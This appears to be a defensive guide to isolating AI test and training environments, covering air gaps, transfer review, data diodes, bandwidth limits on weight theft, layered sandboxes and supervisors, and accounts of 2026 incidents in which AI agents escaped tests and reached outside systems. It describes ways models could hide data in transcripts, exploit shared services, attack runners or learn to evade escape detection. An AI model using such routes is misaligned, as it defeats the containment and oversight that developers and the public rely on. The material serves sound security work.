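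Insiders matter more once the network connection is gone, because people then control every transfer. Someone with permission to carry a drive across the gap can also carry the wrong files, by mistake or on purpose. The CA/Browser Forum therefore requires certificate authorities to have at least two authorised people for physical access to a root system, remove a departing employee's access to their infrastructure within 24 hours, and review accounts every three months. These rules make it harder for one person to steal a key, but they don't help if both people have been deceived about what is on the drive.

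A supposedly air-gapped network may never have been isolated, because someone forgot about a link. A supplier may have installed a modem for remote maintenance, or a laptop may connect to the isolated network one day and the office network the next. In 2017, Tim was concerned about a cable to another system that has no internet connection of its own but has weak access controls. The Forum's current rules address this by requiring equivalent security on every system that shares a network with a certificate authority's infrastructure. Isolated equipment may also gain a connection later, for updates or monitoring, and its documentation may still describe it as air-gapped.

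Isolation delays patching. A connected computer can install a security update within hours of its release, but an isolated one has to wait until somebody carries the update in. Known flaws therefore stay open longer, and an intruder who gets inside may spread more easily than on an ordinary network. This could be worse in an AI test than in a power station, because if the software that confines the sandbox is a year out of date, the model may have learned about its published flaws during training.

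Isolation also slows development. In *Emulating the air-gapped experience*, Grover and Banasik (2025) describe long procurement cycles and limited access to current tools. They announce a virtual imitation of Google's air-gapped product, where developers can work on applications before moving them to the air-gapped system. They were promoting that product, but the delays they describe could plausibly lead staff to look for shortcuts across an air gap.

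Researchers have also shown that computers can send signals across an air gap through physical side effects of their operation. This is one reason very sensitive facilities control the space around their machines as well as the cables.

### A model and its sandbox in one disconnected cluster

Suppose a developer puts a model's weights, the testing program and the sandbox in a single cluster with no outside connection and no wireless hardware. Staff read the model's outputs on screens in the same room and later report the results to colleagues. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes a similar setup as a possible "true air gap" for advanced models, with dedicated equipment physically disconnected from the internet and all other IT systems. Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture told Alspach that air gapping was no longer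 really optional, though Accenture sells technology services.

The cluster meets both of NIST's conditions. The agent's commands cannot reach outside systems over a network, either directly or through a shared service. A remote thief has no connection for copying the weights. Someone would have to carry something across the gap or add a link to get past it.

An air gap does not separate the machines inside the cluster from one another. When an outside institute tests a model through the developer's API, the sandbox and the weights are usually in different organisations' data centres. In an air-gapped cluster they are in the same room, so code that escapes the sandbox may be closer to the weights than in an ordinary online test. It might also alter the scoring program or leave hints for later runs, which would make the results wrong even if no data left the cluster. The developer still needs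 segmentation between the sandbox, the testing program and the servers that hold the weights. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's permissions and giving it short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. Both measures are just as useful in an air-gapped cluster.

Cutting off outside control also restricts a model less than it restricts ordinary malicious software. The makers of Stuxnet had to anticipate conditions inside the plant. A model whose weights are inside the cluster can examine its surroundings and choose its next step without contacting anyone.

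Whether staff are inside the air gap depends on which definition the developer uses. NIST's glossary has a separate entry for a system's "logical perimeter", taken from a 2015 glossary of national security terms. This perimeter includes all intended users who receive output without a reliable human review by an appropriate authority, and the "air gap" is the place where that review happens. A researcher who reads raw output is therefore inside the perimeter with the model, and so is any colleague who receives that output unreviewed. A cluster that has an air gap at its edge under the usual definition has none under this one until somebody reviews what leaves.

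The second definition is a better guide to the remaining risk. Staff can be misled by what they read, and they have accounts on connected systems. If a researcher copies a script written by the model from the cluster and runs it at an office desk, the model's code runs on a connected machine even though every control on the cluster has worked. The transfer is manual and under human control, but nobody has checked what the script will do.

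Reliable review is difficult at the scale of AI testing. If 1,000 test runs each produce 50,000 words of output, one person reading all 50 million words at 250 words a minute would need more than 3,300 hours, or close to two years of full-time work. The developer could instead release only a pass or fail result for each run. That is at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, compared with roughly 300 megabytes for the full text.

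The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, far too much to fit in the text that staff read during a test. But a working attack on a software flaw may fit on a single page, and a researcher could leave with it in a notebook. An air gap is therefore much better at containing the weights than at containing a short, dangerous result that staff have already read.

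## Moving software, data and results across an isolation boundary

An isolated test environment still has to exchange data with the outside. Before a test, staff bring in the model's weights, software libraries, security patches and the test tasks, sometimes with cached web content. Afterwards they need the scores, the logs and a record of what the model did. Every transfer is an exception to the isolation, so it is worth asking whether each one is necessary. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) suggests that before building a new link between networks, organisations consider changing how they work, for instance by doing more of the work inside one network. Staff testing an AI model could analyse transcripts inside the isolated environment and export only the conclusions.

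### Bringing software in

Suppose a team wants to add a library to the package mirror of an air-gapped test cluster. A researcher files a request that gives the reason, the exact version and all the library's dependencies, of which there may be dozens. A colleague approves the list.

Someone then downloads the files on a connected machine and computes each file's hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. If the hash matches the one the supplier published, the file is almost certainly the one the supplier intended. But an intruder who controls the download site could replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature gives better protection because the supplier creates it with a private key, which the intruder would also have to steal. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but the team should get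 that key by a separate route, or the intruder could replace it too.

Staff then scan the files. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) sets out checks for files that cross between networks through a gateway, and most of them work equally well for files on a drive. Staff accept only approved file types, unpack archives, decrypt anything encrypted and confirm that each file follows the rules of its format. They use several antivirus engines, since one may catch what another misses. They also run programs in a separate sandbox and watch for suspicious behaviour, such as unexpected network traffic. They block malicious files and any they cannot inspect, and quarantine suspicious ones until somebody has reviewed them.

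These checks are an imperfect fit for AI testing. A hacking test may include deliberately flawed software and working attack code, so scanners will flag files that the tester needs, and a person will have to approve exceptions. A clean scan of model weights reveals very little, because antivirus software cannot predict how a model will behave. Some file formats for weights can also carry code that runs when someone loads the file, so it is safer to accept formats that hold only numbers and their labels.

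The team copies the approved files to a drive kept for this purpose and takes it to the cluster. The drive carries the same risks as any removable media. At the cluster, a second person computes the hashes again and compares them with the approved list, which should travel separately from the drive. A mismatch means something changed after the first check, through a fault or tampering. If the hashes match, the team can try the library on a spare machine before adding it to the mirror.

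The last step is to record the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) recommends logging who authorised it, what moved, where it came from or went, and when, why and how. It also recommends verifying part of the log at least monthly, or all of it for systems classified SECRET or TOP SECRET. If a supplier later announces that a version of a library contained malicious code, the tester can use the log to find out whether that version entered the cluster and which test runs followed.

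Filling a mirror this way removes the indirect path that a mirror with its own internet connection creates. But a researcher who discovers halfway through a test that a library is missing has to wait for another import.

### Taking results out

Exports from an AI test are harder to check because the model may have written much of the material, often more than staff can read. The team should therefore decide in advance what has to leave, perhaps a task number, a pass or fail result and a running time for each test. A program inside the cluster but outside the model's sandbox writes these values to a file with a fixed format.

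A reviewer then examines the file. For SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, the Australian Signals Directorate requires a "trustworthy source" to authorise an export and sign it digitally. Under the September 2026 edition, this source may be a person or a system, but the chief information security officer must have verified and authorised it. The signature is tied to the exact contents of the file, so it no longer verifies if anyone changes the file between the review and the export.

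When exporting files, staff validate the signature, search all text for keywords and look for security markings that show a file should not leave. They quarantine files that fail. An AI company that holds no classified data does not have to follow these rules, but it could copy most of them at little expense. Its keyword list might contain internal machine names, the first characters of its access keys and the names of unfixed software flaws. After the transfer, the company makes the same kind of record as for an import.

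Human review has limits that extra effort may not overcome. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and can get worse as the material gets longer or arrives more often. It also says reviewers should know the subject, so those checking the results of a hacking test would need to recognise a working attack. Even an expert can miss data hidden in innocent-looking content (steganography). The agency considers filters for complex data able to narrow a hidden channel but unlikely to eliminate it, because there are so many ways to hide data. The guidance predates today's AI agents, and the problem is probably worse when a capable model writes the text, since it can choose every word.

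Narrowing the channel is still worthwhile, and the export format greatly affects how much information can pass through it. Pass or fail results for 1,000 tests can carry at most 125 bytes. Exporting a score from 0 to 100 for each test raises that limit to about 830 bytes, because each score can take 101 values. Free text can carry far more. When staff need transcripts, they can convert them to plain text, which removes hidden fields and active content such as macros but leaves the model's wording unchanged. Recipients should therefore read the text without running any code in it.

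Logs need similar care. A log of an agent's commands is largely text the agent wrote, even though it may look like the output of trusted equipment.

### Data diodes

Carrying drives is slow, so a tester who wants live logs or daily patches may prefer a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. In a simple design, an optical fibre runs from a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no sensor. Unlike a firewall rule about who may open a connection, this hardware guarantees that no change of settings can reverse the flow, even if an intruder controls the computers at both ends.

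Ordinary network software does not work over a diode. Most file transfers use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). Before any of the file moves, the sender requests a connection, the receiver replies and the sender confirms the reply. The receiver then acknowledges the data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. A diode blocks the receiver's first reply, so the sender never starts sending the file.

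Engineers solve this with a proxy, an intermediary program, on each side of the diode. The sending proxy accepts a normal connection from the source machine, sends the replies the source expects and collects the file. It then passes the contents through the diode using a simpler protocol that needs no reply. The receiving proxy puts the file back together, checks it and opens a new connection to the destination. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this a protocol break. It also improves security because the original connection ends at the first proxy, which should stop any malicious traffic that depends on that connection's protocol.

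The source machine cannot receive confirmation that the file reached its destination. Designers usually number the pieces of the file and send some data more than once, so that the receiving proxy can repair small losses. If too much is missing, the proxy can alert staff on its side, who then have to request the file again by other means.

A diode's direction determines what it protects. A diode pointing into a test cluster can deliver patches without giving the weights a way out along that path, but it can also deliver malicious software. If the diode points outwards, staff in a connected office can watch the logs and no outsider can use it to send the model instructions, though a dangerous result could leave in those logs. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, diodes make it harder for an intruder to break in and remove data over the same path. If a tester installs one diode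 in each direction, data can again flow both ways, and the protection depends mostly on the filters beside them.

An automatic link such as a data diode ends a cluster's air gap. The Australian Signals Directorate classes a diode as a permanent connection and a removable drive as a temporary one. It says the temporary connection gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but notes that transfers by drive may lack filtering and detailed records. A well-filtered diode could therefore be safer than a drive that staff carry across without checking its contents.

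### How a cross-domain solution differs from a firewall

A cross-domain solution is a gateway that inspects the data passing through it. It can be a single appliance, but engineers more often build one from data diodes, proxies, content filters and logging systems.

If a firewall rule lets a testing program connect to a results server on port 443, the program could send a score, a transcript or a piece of the weights over that connection. A cross-domain solution would end the connection, extract the file, check that every field holds a permitted value and confirm the file's origin before passing a clean version to the other side.

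The Australian Signals Directorate compares cross-domain solutions with ordinary network gateways, a group that includes firewalls:

| | Network gateway | Cross-domain solution |
|---|---|---|
| Networks it joins | Generally at the same level of trust | At different levels of trust |
| What it controls | Network connections | Transactions between applications |
| What it filters | Protocols | Content |
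| Services it permits | Many | Few |
| Original connection | Generally continues through it | Ends at it |
| Construction | Generally one commercial device | Several trusted subsystems, typically tailored |

Many current firewalls can inspect content too, so the division is less sharp than it appears in the table. Firewalls and cross-domain solutions also differ greatly in the evidence that they work. Engineers design and test a cross-domain solution for one use, and its channels should close if a component fails. No single administrator should be able to change it from end to end. Australian government rules require a cross-domain solution wherever a SECRET or TOP SECRET network connects to a network in another security domain.

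The Australian Signals Directorate expects cross-domain solutions to cost much more to operate than other systems of similar size, and says that approval for one use does not carry over to another. Confidence in the checks also falls as the data becomes more complex. A table of scores is among the easiest exports to check, since a short program can verify every value, and a tester who exports nothing else may not need a full cross-domain solution. Free-text transcripts are among the hardest, because the text itself can contain hidden or dangerous content. A more elaborate gateway would help much less with that than with malicious files.

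### Limits on the rate of outbound traffic

An intruder can disguise a file's contents more easily than its size, so limiting the rate at which data can leave an environment slows the theft of large files even when their contents are disguised. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupy 1 terabyte. At 10 gigabits per second, they could leave in about 13 minutes, possibly before anyone has read the first alert. A limit of 1 megabit per second would extend that to about 93 days.

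| Data | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| Text of 1,000 long test runs | 300 megabytes | 0.24 seconds | 40 minutes |
| A password | 1 kilobyte | Under 1 microsecond | 8 milliseconds |

The limit on outbound data has to apply to the environment's combined traffic. If each of 100 machines may send 1 megabit per second, an intruder who controls all of them could copy out the weights in about 22 hours. A thief might also take a compressed copy. At half a byte per parameter, copying the weights out at a combined 1 megabit per second would take 46 days instead of 93.

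A long transfer gives defenders an advantage only if somebody notices it. Sending continuously at 1 megabit per second moves 10.8 gigabytes a day, which should be easy to spot in a cluster that normally exports 300 megabytes a day, because it is 36 times the usual amount. A thief who added only another 300 megabytes a day to avoid notice would need about nine years to move one terabyte.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the limits as "preliminary". Anthropic's security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is removing weights. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much of its network. It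 also reported that, as a side benefit, setting limits forced its engineers to find out what data was leaving and why.

The limits were still in use in 2026. Anthropic listed them first among ten notable security controls in its February risk report, and included them again in its April risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says in both that the limits make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. This claim is more modest than the 2025 goal, and neither list gives a rate. The security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reported that the limits were again among the ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the caveats concern the rate limits.

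Anthropic also says its protections at this level do not cover the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders (people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights). A rate limit would not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a drive.

A test cluster can probably tolerate a much lower bandwidth limit than a commercial service. One megabit per second carries about 125,000 characters of plain text, which is plenty for test results but far too little for a product with millions of users. But if the same weights are also on that product's servers, a thief will presumably try those servers first.

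Rate limits do little to stop short messages. The password in the table would get out in 8 milliseconds even at the slower rate, and a command that starts an attack on an outside server may be no longer than the password. If the limit were a thousand times lower, at 1 kilobit per second, stealing the weights would take about 250 years, but the password would still get out in 8 seconds. To contain an agent, testers therefore have to block the connections it could use or check each message before it leaves.

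## How an isolated test environment for an AI model is built

Engineers contain an agent with nested controls, so that code that gets past one must still get past the next. From the inside out, these are usually a container, a virtual machine, the physical host and a firewall for the whole cluster. The test also needs supporting services, a link to the model and log storage. Each part depends on an assumption, and parts that share an assumption can fail together.

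After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI began rebuilding its research clusters on the assumption that any single workload, service or machine might be compromised, possibly through an undiscovered flaw. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the standard that one such compromise should not by itself give access to the internet or the company's other internal networks. Any tester can apply the same standard by asking, for each part of an environment, which protections would remain if that part failed.

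### Container and virtual machine

The model's commands usually run in a container. The trade publication The Stack describes the three Linux mechanisms that isolate a container from the rest of the machine. Namespaces hide other processes, files and networks from the programs inside. Control groups limit how much processor time and memory those programs can use. Seccomp can block selected system calls, which are requests a program makes to the kernel, such as to open a file.

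A container protects the host well against ordinary accidents, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder or uses up all the memory. But it shares the host's kernel, so its isolation depends on that kernel having no flaw that a program inside could exploit.

A virtual machine relies on a narrower assumption, that the hypervisor is sound. If it is, code that takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine controls only that virtual machine. OpenAI chose small virtual machines over containers and gVisor for this reason, and now requires them for high-risk or untrusted code. OpenAI also requires stronger isolation for software that a model's output could compromise. A scoring program that opens files written by an agent would be one example.

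The container is still useful inside the virtual machine. In OpenAI's design, the container first limits a program to the files and processes its task needs, and the virtual machine then separates everything inside it from the physical server, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news article *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026).

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) report measurements suggesting that testers shouldn't choose a sandbox by its type alone. They ran five products with default settings on one server and counted how many kinds of system call each made to the host while running a small data-analysis program. They also checked how many of 14 kernel features linked to past attacks remained reachable.

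| Product | Type | Kinds of system call to the host | Risky features within reach, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Virtual machine | 8 | 12 |
| e2b | Virtual machine | 13 | 7 |
| microsandbox | Virtual machine | 25 | 11 |
| gVisor | Imitation kernel | 41 | 5 |
| daytona | Container | 62 | 11 |

The two measures rank the products very differently. The virtual machines made the fewest kinds of call, but gVisor left the fewest risky features within reach. Arrakis left more of these features within reach than the container did, partly because of one default setting. Not every feature within reach can be exploited, so the last column is only a rough guide to danger. The study did not cover leaks through shared hardware or attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes.

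The speed of updates varied even more. Developers of the underlying engines generally had a fix ready the same day when a flaw's announcement was coordinated with them, but products built on those engines took from no time to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. One engine had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat this as a lack of evidence, because its developers ran no continuous automated search for flaws and no academic study had examined it. A virtual machine is still the better starting point for a high-risk test, but the tester should check its version and settings as carefully as its type.

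### The host and two layers of network control

The host can cap a virtual machine's resources or shut it down, but code that takes over the host controls every virtual machine on it. The host should therefore hold no model weights, no keys to the model and no long-lived credentials for other systems. It should also run only tests of similar risk, so that a breakout from one does not expose unrelated work.

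Network rules can be enforced at the sandbox level, the cluster level, or both. Sandbox-level rules can differ between test runs, so each run can reach only its own target machines. But if the host enforces these rules, code that controls the host may be able to change them. Cluster-level rules, enforced on separate equipment or in a cloud provider's network, are usually coarser but keep working if a host is compromised. OpenAI now requires independent rules at both levels for high-risk and untrusted code.

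Independence between layers matters more than the number of layers. Suppose an environment has two layers, each with a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that an agent could use. If the faults are independent, both layers fail in one environment out of 10,000. Now suppose that a single mistake disables both layers in 0.2 per cent of environments, perhaps because one program writes both sets of rules. Even if each layer's overall chance of failure stays at 1 per cent, both fail in about one environment out of 500, roughly 20 times as often. The percentages are invented, but they show why the second layer should have different software, different administrators and its own list of exceptions.

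A workload must also be unable to change its own boundary. In a cloud, any program with the right credential can change firewall rules and routes through the provider's management interface, so code on a test machine that holds such a credential could remove the firewall's restrictions. OpenAI has added controls meant to stop workloads, and any services they compromise, from changing their boundaries or creating new outbound paths. A smaller tester can get much of the same protection by limiting permission to change network rules to an account that no test machine can use.

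OpenAI's rules vary with risk. High-risk workloads are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, though some may use a service that supplies stored web content. Other research workloads may use that service to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest requirements to all cyber-related workloads and to Astra, a model that it thought might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

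According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's cluster keeps some outside connections for performance measurements, logs and authentication, so it is not air-gapped. Each connection needs its own rule and reason, even though the sandboxes never use it directly.

### Package mirrors and other supporting services

Most of the exceptions to an agent's isolation exist because it needs a working computer. Before the redesign, OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own containers, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. The software came from internal package mirrors, partly to reduce direct contact with outside sites and partly because the mirrors were more reliable. Some workloads also had a web cache with centrally enforced rules, which varied in strictness by workload.

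This design was sensible protection against accidental or careless use of the internet, but it depended on the supporting services doing only their intended jobs. A package mirror is often a large commercial program that can also store uploads, manage user accounts and fetch files from other sites. A test only needs the mirror for downloads, and each additional function could turn it into an indirect path to the internet.

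OpenAI is now isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can still reach. A tester could isolate a package mirror by putting it in its own segment with no route to the internet and having staff fill it through a controlled import. The tester could restrict the mirror by allowing only downloads and giving each run its own short-lived credential, so that the mirror's log shows which run made each request. The tester could also replace the mirror with a much simpler program that only serves a fixed folder of files.

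The safest option is to remove the package mirror and copy the libraries into the sandbox before the test begins. The agent can then install only what the designers foresaw, which could lower its score on a task that requires a tool they left out. A large fixed collection of software is a reasonable compromise and will probably make little difference to the results of short tasks.

Name lookups need similar treatment. A test's DNS server can hold a short list of the machines in that test and forward no queries. Copying the list into each sandbox would remove the need for that server. Such changes are harder for a developer with many research groups than for a team that runs one kind of test, because each group may depend on a different function of the same service. Anthropic also retired shared internal services when it tightened its security in 2026.

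### Anthropic's default rules for outside testers

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, after incidents in test environments run by other organisations. By default, the tests run in a hardened sandbox that has no internet access and only a single connection, to the model's API. The API keys are kept outside the sandbox. The tester must verify this setup before every evaluation.

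The sandbox needs hardening because these agents are trying to find and use flaws. Anthropic said the incidents showed it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. It became convinced that the sandbox itself needed strengthening when OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw.

Blocking internet access prevents an agent from damaging outside systems if it misunderstands its task. For example, it may mistake a real website for part of the exercise, or look elsewhere for a solution when its intended target is broken.

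The API connection is necessary when the program that runs the agent is inside the sandbox. Allowing only one known destination keeps the firewall rule simple and makes any attempt to connect elsewhere easy to spot in the log. The tester must still switch off the provider's own web search and code execution.

Code in the sandbox could use an API key to call the model outside the test's limits and without being recorded, or pass the key to someone else. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the key outside the sandbox, on a gateway. The sandbox sends its request to the gateway without a key. The gateway checks that the request is for the permitted model, adds the key, forwards the request to the API and returns the reply. This protects the key only if the gateway runs on a machine that the agent cannot control.

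Anthropic also wants every prompt to set out the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries as instructions. For example, a prompt would say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false. Anthropic thinks a false claim like this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it encountered were real. A prompt can't block a connection, so these instructions supplement the sandbox without replacing any part of it.

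The practices apply wherever partners run cyber evaluations with their own sandboxes, agents or testing programs. Customers who use models with safeguards are exempt. If an evaluation of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic works with the tester to judge whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

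### The choices in the Inspect toolkit

Testers do not have to build everything from scratch to meet these rules. UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit because existing sandboxes were too restrictive for testing general agents. Some could run Python securely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. UK AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt parts of the toolkit.

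The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose runs a group of containers and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, can simulate more complex environments and start or stop containers as demand changes. Proxmox provides virtual machines and is meant for high-risk evaluations.

The tester can set each of the toolkit's three axes (tools, host and network) separately. A test that asks a model questions about code may not need a tool that runs commands. A test of website repair may need to run commands but not need a network, while a hacking test may need strong host protection and a private network of targets. Inspect sends commands into the sandbox from outside, so the tester can often change the sandbox without changing the model or the rest of the testing program.

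An accompanying protocol helps testers match the isolation to the risk. UK AISI intends the people responsible for a project to decide this case by case with its technical leads. This flexibility suits research, but a team could choose the most convenient sandbox for a test that needs the strongest. An organisation can reduce that risk by making virtual machines the default for cyber tests and requiring written approval for anything weaker.

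Even when Inspect runs outside the sandbox, it has to read the output of the agent's commands, which leaves one path out of the sandbox that testers cannot remove. UK AISI acknowledges that a future agent might use this output to attack Inspect itself. The institute is considering defences and also researching protection against misaligned models that deliberately attack their sandboxes.

### Keeping the supervisor and the logs out of reach

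The program that enforces an agent's permissions, often called a supervisor, offers no protection if the agent can take control of it. Similarly, a log inside the sandbox can help with debugging, but an agent that controls the sandbox can alter or delete it. Testers should therefore record tool calls in the runner and blocked connections at the firewall, then send both to a store that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. This preserves entries written before a compromise, though entries written afterwards may be false.

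*Airlock*, a 2026 paper by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft, takes this separation further. The design puts the agent and its supervisor in two confidential virtual machines. The processor and its built-in software protect each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own, so it can reach networks and stored files only by sending requests to the supervisor's machine.

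When the agent tries to open a web connection, a small program on the agent's machine intercepts the attempt and passes it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection from its own machine and replaces the agent's fake credential with the real one. It then passes data between the agent and the outside service. File requests go through a similar check.

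Airlock should keep working even if the agent takes over the kernel of its own virtual machine. The two virtual machines exchange data directly through memory that the host can't read, whereas in ordinary designs the host carries data between them. An optional ledger sends records of the agent's activity to a separate service that only accepts additions. The supervisor opens each new encrypted web connection only after the service has stored its record.

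The researchers built a prototype on a small development board and measured these costs:

| Measurement | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| File access, except writes forced to disk | At most 14% worse |
| Small writes forced to disk one at a time | 35% lower throughput |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 118% slower |
| Network bandwidth between the two machines | 51–70% lower |
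| Average time for a complete agent task | 7% longer, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds |
| Average time with the ledger added | A further 4% longer, 95.0 seconds |

The fall in bandwidth matters little for most agent tasks, because even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, was far more than an agent needs to exchange text. Complete tasks slowed only slightly because waiting for the model took more than 70 per cent of the time. The time spent on local work rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, so a test with a faster model or many local commands would slow down proportionally more. The ledger added about a quarter of a second to each new connection, and a task opened about 15 connections on average.

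These figures are estimates for hardware that the researchers could not yet buy. The board lacked the necessary protection features, so the researchers imitated them in software, and the average task time came from only 12 tasks with six runs each. The comparison system also ran in a confidential virtual machine, so the figures leave out any overhead from moving to one from an ordinary sandbox.

Airlock assumes that the processor, its built-in software and the supervisor's machine can be trusted. Abdollahi and colleagues don't claim to eliminate every hidden channel through shared hardware. The supervisor also cannot detect whether a permitted request has a harmful purpose, so if the policy allows an agent to post to a website, the agent can post something harmful there. A cyber test therefore still needs a very short list of permitted destinations.

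### A worked example for a cyber-capability test

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model can find a hidden piece of text on a simulated company network of five machines. The institute uses the developer's API and runs the testing program outside the sandbox. It could allow these connections and block all others:

| From | To | Purpose | Enforcing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | Agent's virtual machine | Send commands and collect output | Sandbox-level rule that lets only the runner open this connection |
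| Agent's virtual machine | Five target machines | Attack the simulated company | Private network for this run, with no route out |
| Agent's virtual machine | Package mirror | Download software | Rules at both levels, and a mirror that refuses uploads |
| Agent's virtual machine | Name server | Find the target machines | Fixed list of names, with no forwarding |
| Runner | Model gateway | Exchange messages with the model | Credential that expires when the run ends |
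| Model gateway | Developer's API | Run the model | Cluster firewall rule for one destination |
| Runner, host and firewalls | Log store | Record commands and blocked connections | Credentials that can only add entries |
| Staff | Runner | Start and stop the test | Separate administration network |

Only the gateway's connection leaves the institute. If the institute ran a public model on its own servers, it could remove that connection. The mirror and the name server have no rule allowing outbound traffic, so the institute has to update them between tests.

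The institute can apply OpenAI's standard by treating each component in turn as compromised. An agent that fully controls its virtual machine can reach the targets, the mirror and the name server, none of which has a path to the internet. If the agent also takes over the host, the sandbox-level rules may fail, but the cluster firewall still blocks outside connections. The agent could use the host's one permitted connection to add false log entries, but not to erase earlier ones. A compromised mirror cannot contact outside systems either, though it might pass altered software or messages to other runs. Giving each run a fresh copy of the mirror would prevent most of this.

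The runner and the gateway need the most care. Whoever controls the runner can send the model extra requests and falsify the score. Code that takes over the gateway gains the developer's key and a connection to the developer's API. The code can't reach any other address, but the institute would still have to cancel the key and discard the results. The gateway should therefore be a small program with no other job, and the developer should limit what the key can do.

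The exercise also exposes common mistakes in the table. If the institute put the mirror and the gateway on one server to save money, a fault in the mirror could expose the key. If one administrator account controlled both levels of network rules, anyone who stole it could remove both levels. Neither mistake would change the list of connections, so a reviewer also needs to know which machines and accounts the controls share.

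### What changes for reinforcement-learning training

Reinforcement learning uses similar environments to train a model. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A training run might give the model 1,000 tasks at a time with 16 attempts at each, which would require 16,000 sandboxes. A thousand such rounds would produce 16 million attempts. If an agent tried something dangerous once in a million attempts, it would do so about 16 times during the training run, but a test of 10,000 attempts would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including a case.

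In the Airlock prototype, each supervisor's machine used 1 gigabyte of memory, so separate supervisors for 16,000 agents would need 16 terabytes. Developers are therefore likely to share equipment and services between sandboxes, which makes it more important that the remaining controls are independent. Some training tasks also require several agents to work together. OpenAI's design, as 凤凰网 reports it, lets those agents share specified resources and separates the rest, so the boundary sometimes has to surround a group of sandboxes.

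Training also makes a weak boundary more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit it. If an agent gets a higher score by using something outside its environment, training makes that behaviour more likely in later attempts. A model could also learn to evade controls that detect escape attempts. Anthropic adapted its classifier for training environments so that it would not reward such evasion.

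Developers cannot write a connection table by hand for every training environment. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems that included broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat, and restored them only after fixing them. Not all of these were isolation faults, but the figure suggests that developers should enforce one strict network template across the cluster and make each environment request exceptions. A misconfigured environment would then fail to run, which is much safer than running with an open connection.

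The weights are also harder to keep apart from the sandboxes during training. An outside tester can leave them on the developer's servers, but a developer training a model changes the weights constantly and has to copy new versions to the machines that generate the next attempts. The links that carry these copies must be fast, so tight bandwidth limits belong at the edge of the training cluster, with separate rules inside it to block the sandboxes from reaching the weights.

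Rebuilding such a system while research continues slows that research. OpenAI first restored a limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes frontier training resuming with stronger defences, including environments in which models practise without access to the live internet.

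## How isolation failed in the AI test incidents of 2026

Between January and September 2026, AI agents in tests run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly acted on real systems outside those tests. The causes differed. OpenAI had given its sandboxes no direct internet access, but they shared a software service that could reach the internet. One of Anthropic's evaluation partners ran test environments that were connected to the internet, though both companies believed they were not. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Nearly all the published evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong, although METR investigated part of the largest case.

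### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The incident that followed involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release, both running without the production classifiers.

OpenAI intended to keep the agents away from the internet and, in most tests, from one another. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Many workloads used the same Artifactory credential.

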